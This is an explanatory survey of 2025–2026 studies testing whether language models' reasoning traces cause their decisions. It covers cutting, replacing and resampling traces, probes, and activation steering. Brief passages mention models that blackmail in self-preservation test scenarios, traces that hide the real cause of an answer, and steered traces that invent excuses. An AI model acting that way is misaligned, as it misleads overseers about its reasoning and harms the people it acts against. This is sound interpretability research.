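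Rewording the instructions is a closer match for a change in reasoning style than editing the Reddit posts. Small edits to the posts, such as changing the weather, flipped only 7.5% of verdicts, so the explanation-first prompt would look much more powerful by comparison. But those edits changed the story, not the instructions, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured their effect on the full set of posts.

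The averages also hide differences between models. Asking for the explanation first flipped more verdicts than moving the instructions for DeepSeek V3 (by 8 percentage points) and Qwen2.5 72B (by 9), but with 100 posts per model, gaps of that size could be chance. For GPT-4.1, moving the instructions flipped more verdicts, by 18 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

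## Experiments that cut, replace or resample the reasoning text

An instruction to reason in a particular way can shift a model's decision before the model writes any reasoning. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the reasoning trace. They cut the trace short, replace it with other text, or have the model regenerate part of it, then check whether the decision changes. This requires access to the raw trace and a way to make the model continue from a chosen point, so almost all recent experiments of this kind use open models.

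### Stopping the trace early

Forced answer completion shows what a model would answer if it had to stop reasoning at a given point. For a loan application, it works like this:

1. Let the model write a full trace and its decision, and split the trace into sentences.
2. Give the model the application again with an empty trace, a marker that ends the reasoning, and an opening such as "The decision is". Record whether it continues with "approve" or "deny".
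3. Do the same with the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on to the end.

The resulting list of answers is the answer trajectory, $(A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n)$, where $A_i$ is the answer after $i$ sentences. The last switch is the last place where two neighboring answers differ. If the answers are approve, approve, deny, approve, deny, deny, deny, the last switch occurs at the fourth sentence, and the two sentences after it don't change the answer. The researcher chooses where to cut, whereas a token limit cuts off only the longest traces.

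In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran this test on a 175-billion-parameter chat model, using eight multiple-choice tasks. The traces averaged only four sentences. On three sets of school science questions, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

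The gain in accuracy poorly predicted how much the answers depended on the trace. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%. Yet answers depended on the trace more on LogiQA than on any other task except AQuA, so reasoning must have changed nearly as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* applied the method in April 2026 to the much longer traces of current open models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems with numerical answers, writing a search query, and choosing one tool from a list. Forced answers often flickered, with two or three brief changes per trace on the first two tasks. The researchers therefore also computed smoothed trajectories, which count a new answer only after it has lasted several sentences. The smoothed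 results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Task | Answer changed at least once | Average tokens after the last switch |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 33.0% | 867 |
| Numerical answer | 76.5% | 1,193 |
| Search query | 37.0% | 107 |
| Choice of tool | 1.2% | 856 |

Across all tasks, the paper reports that the answer changed on 32% of queries and that about 760 tokens followed the last change. Both figures match the smoothed trajectories. Without smoothing, the paper's results give about 37% of queries and 550 tokens. The mix of tasks affects the percentage even more, since the answer would have changed on 76.5% of queries in a test with only mathematics.

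Tool choices hardly changed in any of the models, perhaps because most requests had only one suitable tool. (The 856 tokens for tools seem to cover only the dozen or so queries where the choice changed.) But reasoning raised accuracy by 17 points when Han and colleagues' business assistant had to pick one of seven actions under an unfamiliar policy.

The last switch also came well before the end on harder tests, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, where 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens came after it. A probe that estimated whether the answer had settled could cut some of this text, letting Qwen3-4B stop about 500 tokens sooner with a loss of less than 2% in accuracy.

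Reasoning can still serve a purpose after the forced answer has settled, because only the complete trace shows which change of answer was the last. Suppose a model checks its arithmetic at the end of every trace and finds an error in one trace out of 20. The check changes nothing in the other 19, but a model that skipped it would miss the one correction.

A forced answer can also differ from the answer the model would have reached by continuing. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) gave models the first fifth of another model's trace, in cases where that part had led the other model to a wrong answer. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, models that had to answer at once were right 21% to 34% of the time, depending on the pair of models, while those that could reason further first were right 43% to 68% of the time.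 A model that answers "deny" when stopped halfway through a trace could therefore still have a good chance of approving if it continued.

### The step at which an answer becomes stable

In *Decide Early*, an answer counts as settled when the top choice stops changing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked at the model's confidence as well. They used forced answer completion after every sentence and recorded $p_i$, the probability of the most likely answer after $i$ sentences. Their commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

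$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

Confidence in the answer usually rose in one jump. For gpt-oss-20b on a set of competition problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. When the jump occurred depended mainly on the model. It came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens for Gemma 4, depending on the test, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Models often went on hedging and rechecking after the jump, but their confidence stayed high.

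Some traces reached the boundary only after one or more confident wrong guesses. On the competition problems, these traces were more than twice as long as the others (688 tokens versus 306). Separate traces for the same problem tended to contain the same wrong guesses, so the guesses weren't purely random.

Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which the model was wrong without reasoning and much more confident of the right answer with it. Their results therefore show where reasoning takes effect in these traces, but not how often it takes effect in general.

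They also damaged the text on each side of the boundary. In gpt-oss-20b's traces for a mathematics competition, they changed some of the numbers by up to 5 and made the model answer again.

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, numbers changed before the boundary | Same answer, numbers changed after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly mattered more, but the comparison was uneven. The model still had all the correct earlier work when the researchers changed the later numbers, but only the damaged part when they changed the earlier ones. With half of the later numbers changed, the answer still differed in 28% of runs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the later text has little or no effect.

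Ballon and colleagues cut the traces of five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models at every tenth of their length. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from between 31% and 42% with an empty trace to between 49% and 73% with the full one, and the steepest gains came in the last 40% of the text. These late gains are compatible with the finding of early commitment. If each answer settles in a single jump, but at a different point on each question, the average over many questions will rise gradually.

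Reasoning also turned 7% to 11% of the GPQA answers from right to wrong. Accuracy still rose by at least 18 points, so the full trace must have changed the answer on at least about a third of the questions.

### Types of model

How much the reasoning text matters also depends on the model's training. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared eight models on multiple-choice questions, including common-sense and law-school admission questions. They chose mostly tasks on which earlier work had found that reasoning helped little. The table shows how often the answer after reasoning differed from the answer before it.

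| Type of model | Answer changed |
|---|---|
| Distilled (learned from the traces of a stronger reasoning model) | 65% |
| Ordinary chat model | 25% |
| Trained to reason by reinforcement learning | 24% |

Part of the difference arises because the distilled models began with their probability spread over several options, so they hardly had an initial decision to change. If a model's first answer is a random guess among five options, its final answer will differ from that guess 80% of the time, however it gets there. The distilled models' reasoning did produce their decisions, but 65% shouldn't be read as how often it overturned an earlier decision. The reinforcement-trained models changed their answers about as rarely as the chat models did, but more of their changes were corrections.

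Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added a hint to some prompts, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored a certain option. In some cases the model switched to that option without mentioning the hint in its trace. If the hint had settled the answer immediately, confidence in that option should have been high from the start. In two distilled models it often rose during the trace instead, so the trace helped to produce the answer even though it left out the real cause. In the reinforcement-trained models, confidence was high from the start even when the trace acknowledged the hint. The experiment therefore found both combinations described at the outset, an unfaithful trace that influences the answer and a more faithful one that has little influence.

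### Replacing the trace with other text

Cutting a reasoning trace removes its content, but also shortens and interrupts the text. To find out which of these matters, researchers can replace the trace with other text. Ballon and colleagues tested three replacements of equal length and compared the accuracy of each with the accuracy of an empty trace. The ranges cover five models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

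| Text in the reasoning block | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Most of the gain came from the information in the trace about the specific question. Length alone produced almost no gain, and the same was true of text that merely looked like reasoning. The shuffled trace kept some of the gain, probably because it still contained the important facts and perhaps the answer.

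A trace from a different question isn't a neutral control, because it can itself mislead the model. If it ends by choosing option C, the model may choose C too. Formatting had a similar effect in Qwen3-8B. About 27% of its traces contained a command for putting a box around the answer, which biased the forced answer towards "A". As a result, the model was less accurate with the full trace than with the first 90% of it.

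Lanham and colleagues had already tried two milder replacements. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over answering without reasoning, and it slightly lowered accuracy on some tasks, perhaps because the model had never seen such text in training. Paraphrased traces gave about the same accuracy as the originals, which suggests that the benefit did not depend on the exact wording.

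The researchers also inserted mistakes into the reasoning text and let the model continue. In one example, the model was clearly using the figures in that text. The problem required 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and picked 4.67%.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied how training can make a model's reasoning depart from ordinary language. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics. To rule out the possibility that the models used the reasoning trace only as extra time to compute, they replaced each trace with five traces of similar length from other questions and measured the probability of the original answer. It typically fell by 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 0.30 to 0.77 for Llama 3.2 1B. For one version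 of Gemma 3 1B, it fell by only 0.05.

So in most versions, the answer depended on the words in the trace. But this result is easy to get on such problems, because a trace that ends with "54 muffins" will make 54 a likely answer to any question, which lowers the probability of every other number.

### Dependence on content and on format

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tested a decision that involves no arithmetic. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. In cases where silence was right, it chose to speak 98.9% of the time with reasoning off and 23.2% of the time with reasoning on.

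Mendi and Bent then cut each trace in half, which changed 27.7% of the decisions. Replacing the reasoning with neutral text of the same length changed 40.3%, nearly all from silence to speaking. They conclude that a disrupted trace pushes the model back to what it does without reasoning, so simple cutting overstates how much the decision depends on content. They measure the effect of content by the difference between the two rates. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the decisions than the neutral text did.

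The filler test doesn't fully separate the effect of losing the argument from the effect of the interruption. It removed all the reasoning, while the cut removed only half, so filler would also be expected to change more decisions if the content mattered a great deal. Keeping the first half of the trace and replacing the second with filler would allow a closer comparison with the cut. The experiment does show that the flip rate after cutting reflects both effects.

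The size of the content effect also varied between training runs. Mendi and Bent trained the model further with the same reward in three separate runs. Keeping half of the real reasoning preserved more decisions than filler did in the first and third runs, by 4.6 and 11.0 points, but fewer in the second, by 7.0 points.

In this task the decision seems to have formed late. Three-quarters of the way through the trace, a probe predicted the decision only slightly better than a classifier that read only the conversation. At the end the probe was almost always right, but the trace may have stated the decision by then. Confidence-based measures, such as the one Scalena and colleagues used, were uninformative because Qwen3-8B gave its one-token decision a probability near 1 whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted.

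### One model's trace in another model

If the trace determines the decision, different models should reach the same decision after reading the same trace. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested this in January 2026 with seven open reasoning models. The task was to judge how two short texts relate, for example whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. People often disagree about such items, and each one had labels from 100 annotators. The researchers gave every model the traces of every other model, which makes 49 combinations, and split the results with an analysis of variance:

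$$y_{mt} = \mu + a_m + b_t + e_{mt}.$$

Here $y_{mt}$ is the average score when model $m$ reads traces from model $t$, $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is the effect of the model that answers, $b_t$ is the effect of the model that produced the trace, and $e_{mt}$ is the remainder.

The source of the trace explained about 99% of the variance in accuracy, which depends only on the top choice. A model's full ranking of the options depended mostly on the model itself. On the two sets of items with three options, the answering model explained 71% and 82% of the variance in how well its ranking matched the annotators' ranking, while the trace explained 13% and 3%. In a loan case, for example, two models that read the same trace might both favor "deny", but one might rank conditional approval second and the other full approval. If answers are sampled randomly and "deny" has a probability of 70%,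 the ranking of the other options affects the remaining 30% of answers.

The 99% is weaker than it sounds because it is a share of the variation in average accuracy, and that variation was small. On one of the sets, the seven models scored between 61% and 69% with their own traces.

On that set, the source of the trace explained 38% of the variance after 80% of the text, 65% after 90%, and 99.5% at the end. On the other set with three options, the figure rose more sharply, from 44% to 98.6% in the last tenth. A trace usually states its conclusion there, so the second model may simply have copied it. A stricter test would remove the conclusion before the swap, as Yuan and colleagues did when they cut their honesty traces just before the choice.

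### Splitting the variance between traces

Researchers can also leave the model's reasoning unedited. They sample several reasoning traces for the same prompt, then sample several answers after each trace.

The law of total variance then gives the share of the variation that comes from the choice of trace. Let $D$ be 1 if the model approves a loan and 0 if it denies it, and let $p_r$ be the probability of approval after trace $r$. Then

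$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_r\,[\,p_r(1-p_r)\,]}_{\text{within traces}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_r(p_r)}_{\text{between traces}}.$$

Suppose half of the traces lead to approval 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The model approves half of the time overall, so the total variance in its decisions is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance within any one trace is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The approval probabilities lie 0.4 above or below their average, so the variance between traces is 0.4² = 0.16. The choice of trace therefore accounts for 0.16 / 0.25 = 64% of the total variance.

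The same split separates the three invented loan models from the beginning, including the two whose approval rates were identical:

| Invented model | Total variance | Within traces | Between traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive traces | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Idle traces | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reversal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With few answers per trace, chance makes the traces look more different than they are. The idle model has a 50% chance of approving after any trace, but it might approve four times out of five after one trace and only once out of five after another. With five answers per trace, the observed variance between traces would average 0.25 / 5 = 0.05 instead of zero. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the variance within traces divided by the number of answers per trace.

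Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, made this kind of comparison for whether a model refuses a request or complies with it. They gave four open reasoning models 1,946 prompts, had each model write five traces per prompt, and sampled five outputs after each trace. A separate grader, which didn't see the trace, scored each output from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. They then compared the standard deviation of all the scores for a prompt with the average standard deviation of the five scores from each trace.

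Fixing the trace reduced the variation in all four models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation after a fixed trace was 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the trace existed. But this model refused so consistently that its outputs varied little even without a fixed trace. Individual prompts give clearer evidence. In every model, some prompts had a standard deviation of about 0.5 over all outputs and close to zero after a fixed trace, which is the pattern that decisive traces would produce.

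A small drop would prove little in this design, because a standard deviation from five outputs tends to be lower than one from 25. If the trace had no effect and each output were equally likely to score 0 or 1, the average standard deviation would still fall from about 0.49 with 25 outputs to 0.43 with five. A drop from 0.5 to almost zero is much larger. Standard deviations also don't add up as variances do, so subtracting the standard deviation within traces from the total doesn't give the share due to the trace. In the loan example, the standard deviations are 0.3 within traces, 0.4 between them and 0.5 in total.

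This result doesn't show which part of the trace mattered. To find out, researchers can apply the formula to just the first few sentences, having the model write the rest again each time. The share of the variance explained by the opening can only grow as the opening gets longer, and a steep rise marks the text that settles the decision.

### Text the model wouldn't have written

The main objection to cutting or replacing the reasoning text is that the model must then continue from text it would rarely produce. A trace that stops mid-argument or turns into filler may cause behavior that never occurs in normal use. The model might also detect the change and respond to it.

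The risk that models notice edits to their reasoning seems to be the smaller problem. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that recent reasoning models were only slightly good at detecting edits, and did about as well with other models' traces as with their own. They also struggled to identify what had changed. But unusual text can affect a model even if the model can't report anything wrong with it, as the filler in *Why2Speak* did.

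*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that adds a hint to the reasoning of three open models and compares 100 outputs per query with 100 from runs without the hint. If the hint changes the outputs, the model must be using its reasoning trace. How much we can learn from this about ordinary decisions depends on whether the model would ever have written such a hint itself.

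Resampling avoids the objection because the model writes all the text. The researcher goes back to a point in the trace, lets the model continue many times, and groups the continuations by what comes next. Suppose a loan trace begins "The income is steady". The next sentence is about debts in 60 of 100 continuations, and 45 of those (75%) end in denial. It is about savings in the other 40, and 10 of those (25%) end in denial. Everything before that sentence is identical, and only the random draw of tokens determines which sentence comes next, so the difference in denial rates is an effect of the text from that sentence on. Comparing finished traces from separate runs can't establish this.

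Macar and colleagues found that, on decision tasks, editing a model's reasoning from outside had smaller and less stable effects than resampling it. If that holds generally, studies that insert or rewrite sentences may underestimate how much reasoning can change a decision. Mendi and Bent's results suggest that studies that cut reasoning may overestimate the effect.

Models also tend to repeat what a researcher removes. Suppose a trace that mentions the applicant's debts leads to denial 80% of the time, and one that doesn't leads to denial 30% of the time. If the researcher deletes the sentence about debts and the model mentions them again in 70% of continuations, the denial rate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%. The deletion appears to lower the rate by 15 points, but the true difference between traces with and without the debts is 50 points. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many rounds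 of resampling it takes to remove an idea, and measure its effect only in traces where it never appears. In test scenarios where a model may resort to blackmail, they found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did so, although a reader might well have taken them for the motive.

Resampling can compare only texts that the model sometimes writes. If every trace for an application mentions the debts, the researcher has to edit the trace to see how mentioning them affects the decision. The reversal model is the extreme case, because resampling would show no variation even though reasoning overturns every decision.

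## Predicting the decision before the reasoning is written

Several 2026 studies found that a probe can often predict a model's final decision just after the model has read the prompt, before it writes any reasoning. Some of the researchers conclude that the model has already decided by then and that the reasoning mostly justifies its choice. The predictions are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem.

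### How to train and test a probe

At every token, each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers called activations. To train a probe on them, a researcher with 1,000 loan applications could proceed like this:

1. Run the model on every application with reasoning on. Save the activations at the last token of the prompt, along with the final decision.
2. Take 800 applications, average the activations separately for approvals and denials, and subtract one average from the other: $\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{approve}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{deny}}$.
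3. Score each of the other 200 by how closely its activations point in the direction of $\mathbf{w}$.

Many studies use logistic regression in the second step to find the weights that best separate the two groups. They also rotate the test set so that every application is held out once.

Held-out cases are essential because a probe with many inputs and few examples can fit its training data perfectly even if there is no real signal, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) notes for a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples. That study also repeated its whole procedure 200 times with shuffled labels to measure the score expected by chance. The labels need checking too. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) found that a probe's accuracy on the same activations fell from 99.9% to 75.0% when they replaced labels from keyword rules with labels from a language model.

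Most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen approved application scores higher than a randomly chosen denied one, with ties counting as half. If two approved applications score 0.9 and 0.6 and two denied ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the approved application scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

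Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of approvals that the probe predicts correctly and the share of denials that it predicts correctly. It requires a cutoff that turns the probe's scores into predictions. If a model denies 90 of 100 applications, a probe that always predicts "deny" has an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

### Yes-or-no answers

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks: spotting anachronisms, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and checking whether a conclusion follows from stated facts. The researchers trained each probe on 500 questions and tested it on 500 others. For 50 correct answers per model and task, they also replaced the trace with either dots or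 a version that GPT-5 had edited to imply the wrong answer.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The ranges cover the five models. Prediction was weakest on logic, where reasoning generally improved the models' accuracy most, so they probably worked out many of those answers while writing the reasoning.

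The probes were almost perfect on anachronisms, yet a misleading trace changed more than half of the answers in every model. Cox and colleagues suggest that the model forms an answer early but that later text can override it, which is a much weaker claim than saying the decision is final before the reasoning starts.

The results were also weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model tested, which had a considerably lower AUROC than the chat models on every task except anachronisms.

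### Tool calls

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, deciding whether to call a tool, such as a weather lookup, or reply without one, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Before the first reasoning token, the best probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The predictions got worse about 5% of the way into the trace and recovered by the end. Probes at the start and end of the trace agreed on more than 80% of cases.

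Some of these decisions are easy to predict from the request itself. Part of BFCL consists of requests that none of the available tools can handle, and the rest are straightforward requests that a tool can handle. A probe could do well on BFCL just by detecting whether a tool fits the request, which nearly determines the right answer. A text classifier given only the request and the list of tools would be a useful comparison.

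### Steering the decision

A probe's direction may predict a decision without playing any part in producing it. Activation steering, which Lin and colleagues used for emotions, can test this. It changes the activations at one layer to

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the original list of activations, $\mathbf{v}$ is the average difference between tool and no-tool cases, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative one pushes it away. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the decision, with 100 cases in each direction.

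| Model and requests | Reasoning | Steered away from a tool | Steered towards a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | On | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | On | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | On | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | On | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so the reversals weren't just the effect of disturbing the model.

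Qwen's decisions were easier to reverse with reasoning on. If the model had already decided and the trace had no effect, reasoning should have made little difference. A longer output may give the steering more tokens to act on, or the steering may change what the model writes, and the text then changes the decision. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found support for the second explanation in a test on refusals, where traces written under steering kept 48% of its effect after the steering stopped.

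The steered traces often justified the new choice. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play a song, but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model responded that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote that the request was about playing music, not the volume, but that the correct action was still to set the volume to 100.

Two language models sorted the steered traces into six types. They agreed on the type of 161 traces in which the decision flipped towards a tool, and 156 of these either invented a fact or dismissed an obstacle with a weak excuse. Only 4 of the 88 agreed traces that flipped away from a tool did the same. Most of the 88 hedged at length, wavered, or argued smoothly for the other choice. The difference makes sense because calling a tool that doesn't fit requires an excuse, while raising doubts is enough to justify declining one.

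Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret the invented reasons as rationalization after the fact. But the model writes the invented reason before it calls the tool, so the reason may have helped cause the call.

Steering by Cox and colleagues produced some cases that are harder to explain that way. In one, Gemma 2 2B correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit but then contradicted its own reasoning by calling the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. However, the researchers steered every token the model wrote, including the answer, so they may have changed the answer directly, as they acknowledge. Such cases were also a minority of the 200 flipped traces that a judge model labelled twice. In the first round, it labelled only 40 as having true premises and a conclusion that doesn't follow, compared with 47 that had false premises and a conclusion that does follow, and 108 that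 had both faults.

Steering along a probe's direction doesn't always work. Jia and Mu trained probes to predict whether a model would follow an error inserted into its reasoning. The probes performed well above chance, but steering along a single direction failed to change the behavior in 11,556 attempts.

### Refusing or complying

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora combined a probe with two tests of what the reasoning adds. They gave harmful and harmless prompts to four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers counted a final response as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers labelled it as one.

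The probe on the activations at the first token of the trace had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 and a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. Pooling harmful and harmless prompts raised the AUROC to between 0.90 and 0.97, probably because the probe could then also use differences between the two kinds of prompt. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

A control classifier trained on only the first word of the trace had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60, so that word alone was a poor predictor of the decision. But reasoning traces tend to open with the same few words, so this control was bound to do badly. A classifier given the whole prompt might still match the probe.

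The second test measured how much the outcome still varied once part of the trace existed. For each prompt, the researchers wrote eight traces, cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from each cut. If $q_{m,B}$ is the share of refusals after the first $B$ percent of trace $m$, then

$$\text{continuation variance}(B) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[\,4\,q_{m,B}\,(1-q_{m,B})\,\big].$$

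The factor of 4 makes the maximum 1, which occurs when half of the responses are refusals. If 95% are refusals, the value is 0.19. With eight responses per cut, a model that refused at random half the time would average 0.875. The value was below 0.2 for all four models after the first fifth of the trace, and it fell further as more of the trace was included.

The researchers take this as evidence that thinking mostly carries out a decision made early. However, the formula measures only the variation after each cut, which can be low because either the prompt or the first fifth of the trace determined the outcome. The invented model with decisive traces, for example, has a continuation variance of zero after a full trace, although the prompt alone does not determine the outcome. Separating these explanations requires comparing $q_{m,B}$ across different traces for the same prompt. The variance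 could also be zero at both 20% and 40% even if every response changed from refusal to compliance in between.

The third test compared each model's majority labels with reasoning off and on, using 32 runs per prompt in each mode. Reasoning changed the majority label on 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. The upper figure is well above the 1% to 9% that Madur found for moral verdicts, though the prompts in this test came from difficult benchmarks. The changes didn't make any model better at both refusing harmful prompts and complying with harmless ones. Three models tended to comply more often with both kinds of prompt, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

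The researchers also looked for points where a trace swung between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Only 15% to 34% of traces contained such a swing. They sampled 100 responses before and after each swing and found no significant change in 71% to 92% of cases. About three-quarters of the swings occurred when at least 95% of responses already had the same outcome. The significant changes were nearly always in the direction the text suggested.

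### Replacing the trace's activations

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, tried to measure directly whether an answer bypasses the written reasoning. They ran a model with a trace, then replaced the activations at the trace's tokens with activations from a run that had no trace. If the answer depends on the trace, its probability should fall. As a control, they replaced the activations at an equal number of tokens outside the trace. Their measure of the trace's influence is

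$$\text{influence} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{trace}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{trace}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the resulting drop in the logarithm of the answer's probability. The bypass score is 1 minus the influence.

The main test used eight prompts and a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The written reasoning had zero influence on the answers to both factual questions and at most 0.125 on the three arithmetic problems. On the three logic problems, its influence was 0, 0.367 and 0.564. The researchers conclude that the answer usually bypasses the written reasoning.

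Eight prompts can't support that, and more fundamentally, the score can miss a strong dependence on the trace. If replacing the trace's activations makes the answer about seven times less likely, a drop of 2, and replacing other tokens as a control does the same, the influence is zero and the bypass score is 1, even though the answer depended heavily on the trace. In two of the four cases with zero influence, replacing other tokens had large effects. Averaging over layers hides more of the influence. One arithmetic problem averaged 0.08 but reached the maximum of 1 in some layers. The difference between factual and logic questions fits the results of Cox and colleagues, but the size of the bypass is very uncertain.

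### Why predictable doesn't mean decided

A probe may do well just by detecting how clear-cut each case is. Suppose a model always approves some loan applications, always denies an equal number, and decides the rest as if by coin toss. A probe that recognizes the three groups, but has no information about how any coin toss will land, would score as follows:

| Share of coin-toss cases | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
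|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.995 | 95% |
| 30% | 0.955 | 85% |
| 50% | 0.875 | 75% |

If $c$ is the share of coin-toss cases, the AUROC is $1 - c^2/2$. It stays high because the probe can misrank a pair only when both cases are coin tosses, and such pairs are rare. Most of the scores that Ri and colleagues report would be possible even if a third of the prompts were coin tosses. The actual share may be smaller, since a real probe also makes mistakes on clear cases.

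Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits AUROC into two parts to show the same problem:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

The first part compares runs of the same item that ended differently, the second compares runs of different items, and $\lambda$ is the share of pairs that come from the same item. With one run per item, as in the probe test by Ri and colleagues, $\lambda$ is zero, so the score includes no comparisons between runs of the same item.

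*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe can predict well whether a model will solve a mathematics problem after only a few reasoning tokens. It compares the probe with the length of the text and the model's uncertainty about the next token, neither of which directly measures the problem's difficulty. Bulut rebuilt a published early-token probe of this kind and got an AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens when attempts at all problems were pooled. Among attempts at the same problem, the AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing. On 192,000 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, a measure of difficulty that did not use the reasoning trace reached 0.873. A later probe designed to detect differences between attempts at the same problem picked up a small signal, mostly from three problems.

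Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, also found that activations before the first token contain a lot of information about difficulty. For GPT-OSS-20B, a simple probe's AUROC for predicting success on mathematics problems fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort, although the model solved more problems at high effort. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so much of the information was present in a form that the simple probe couldn't use. The simple probe's decline therefore may not mean that longer reasoning determines more of the outcome.

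A decision can be predictable and still depend entirely on reasoning. Anyone who can add could predict that a model will answer 936 to 347 + 589, but the model may need to write down the steps to get there. Similarly, in Cox's results, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms from 75.2% to 87.0%, so at least about 12% of its answers changed. Yet the probe predicted its post-reasoning answers with an AUROC of 1.000. The prompts with and without reasoning differed somewhat, but the result resembles the invented reversal model.

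The answer a model leans toward early on is not always its final answer. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a model's activations indicated the wrong answer, "walk", before it had written any answer, even in the rare runs that ended with the right one.

### Tests that would tell them apart

Most of these explanations make different predictions, so researchers can test them on loan applications.

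1. **Compare the probe with the prompt's text.** Train a second classifier on the words of the application alone. If it does as well, the probe may be picking up only what makes a case clear-cut. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), four simple features of the question, including its length and number of premises, beat every probe on activations from before the answer.
2. **Score only the open cases.** Run each application 50 times and keep those approved in 20% to 80% of runs. Then compare approving and denying runs of the same application. Before the first token the AUROC has to be 0.5, because the model's state is the same in every run. Repeating the test after each sentence shows when the outcome of a particular run becomes predictable.
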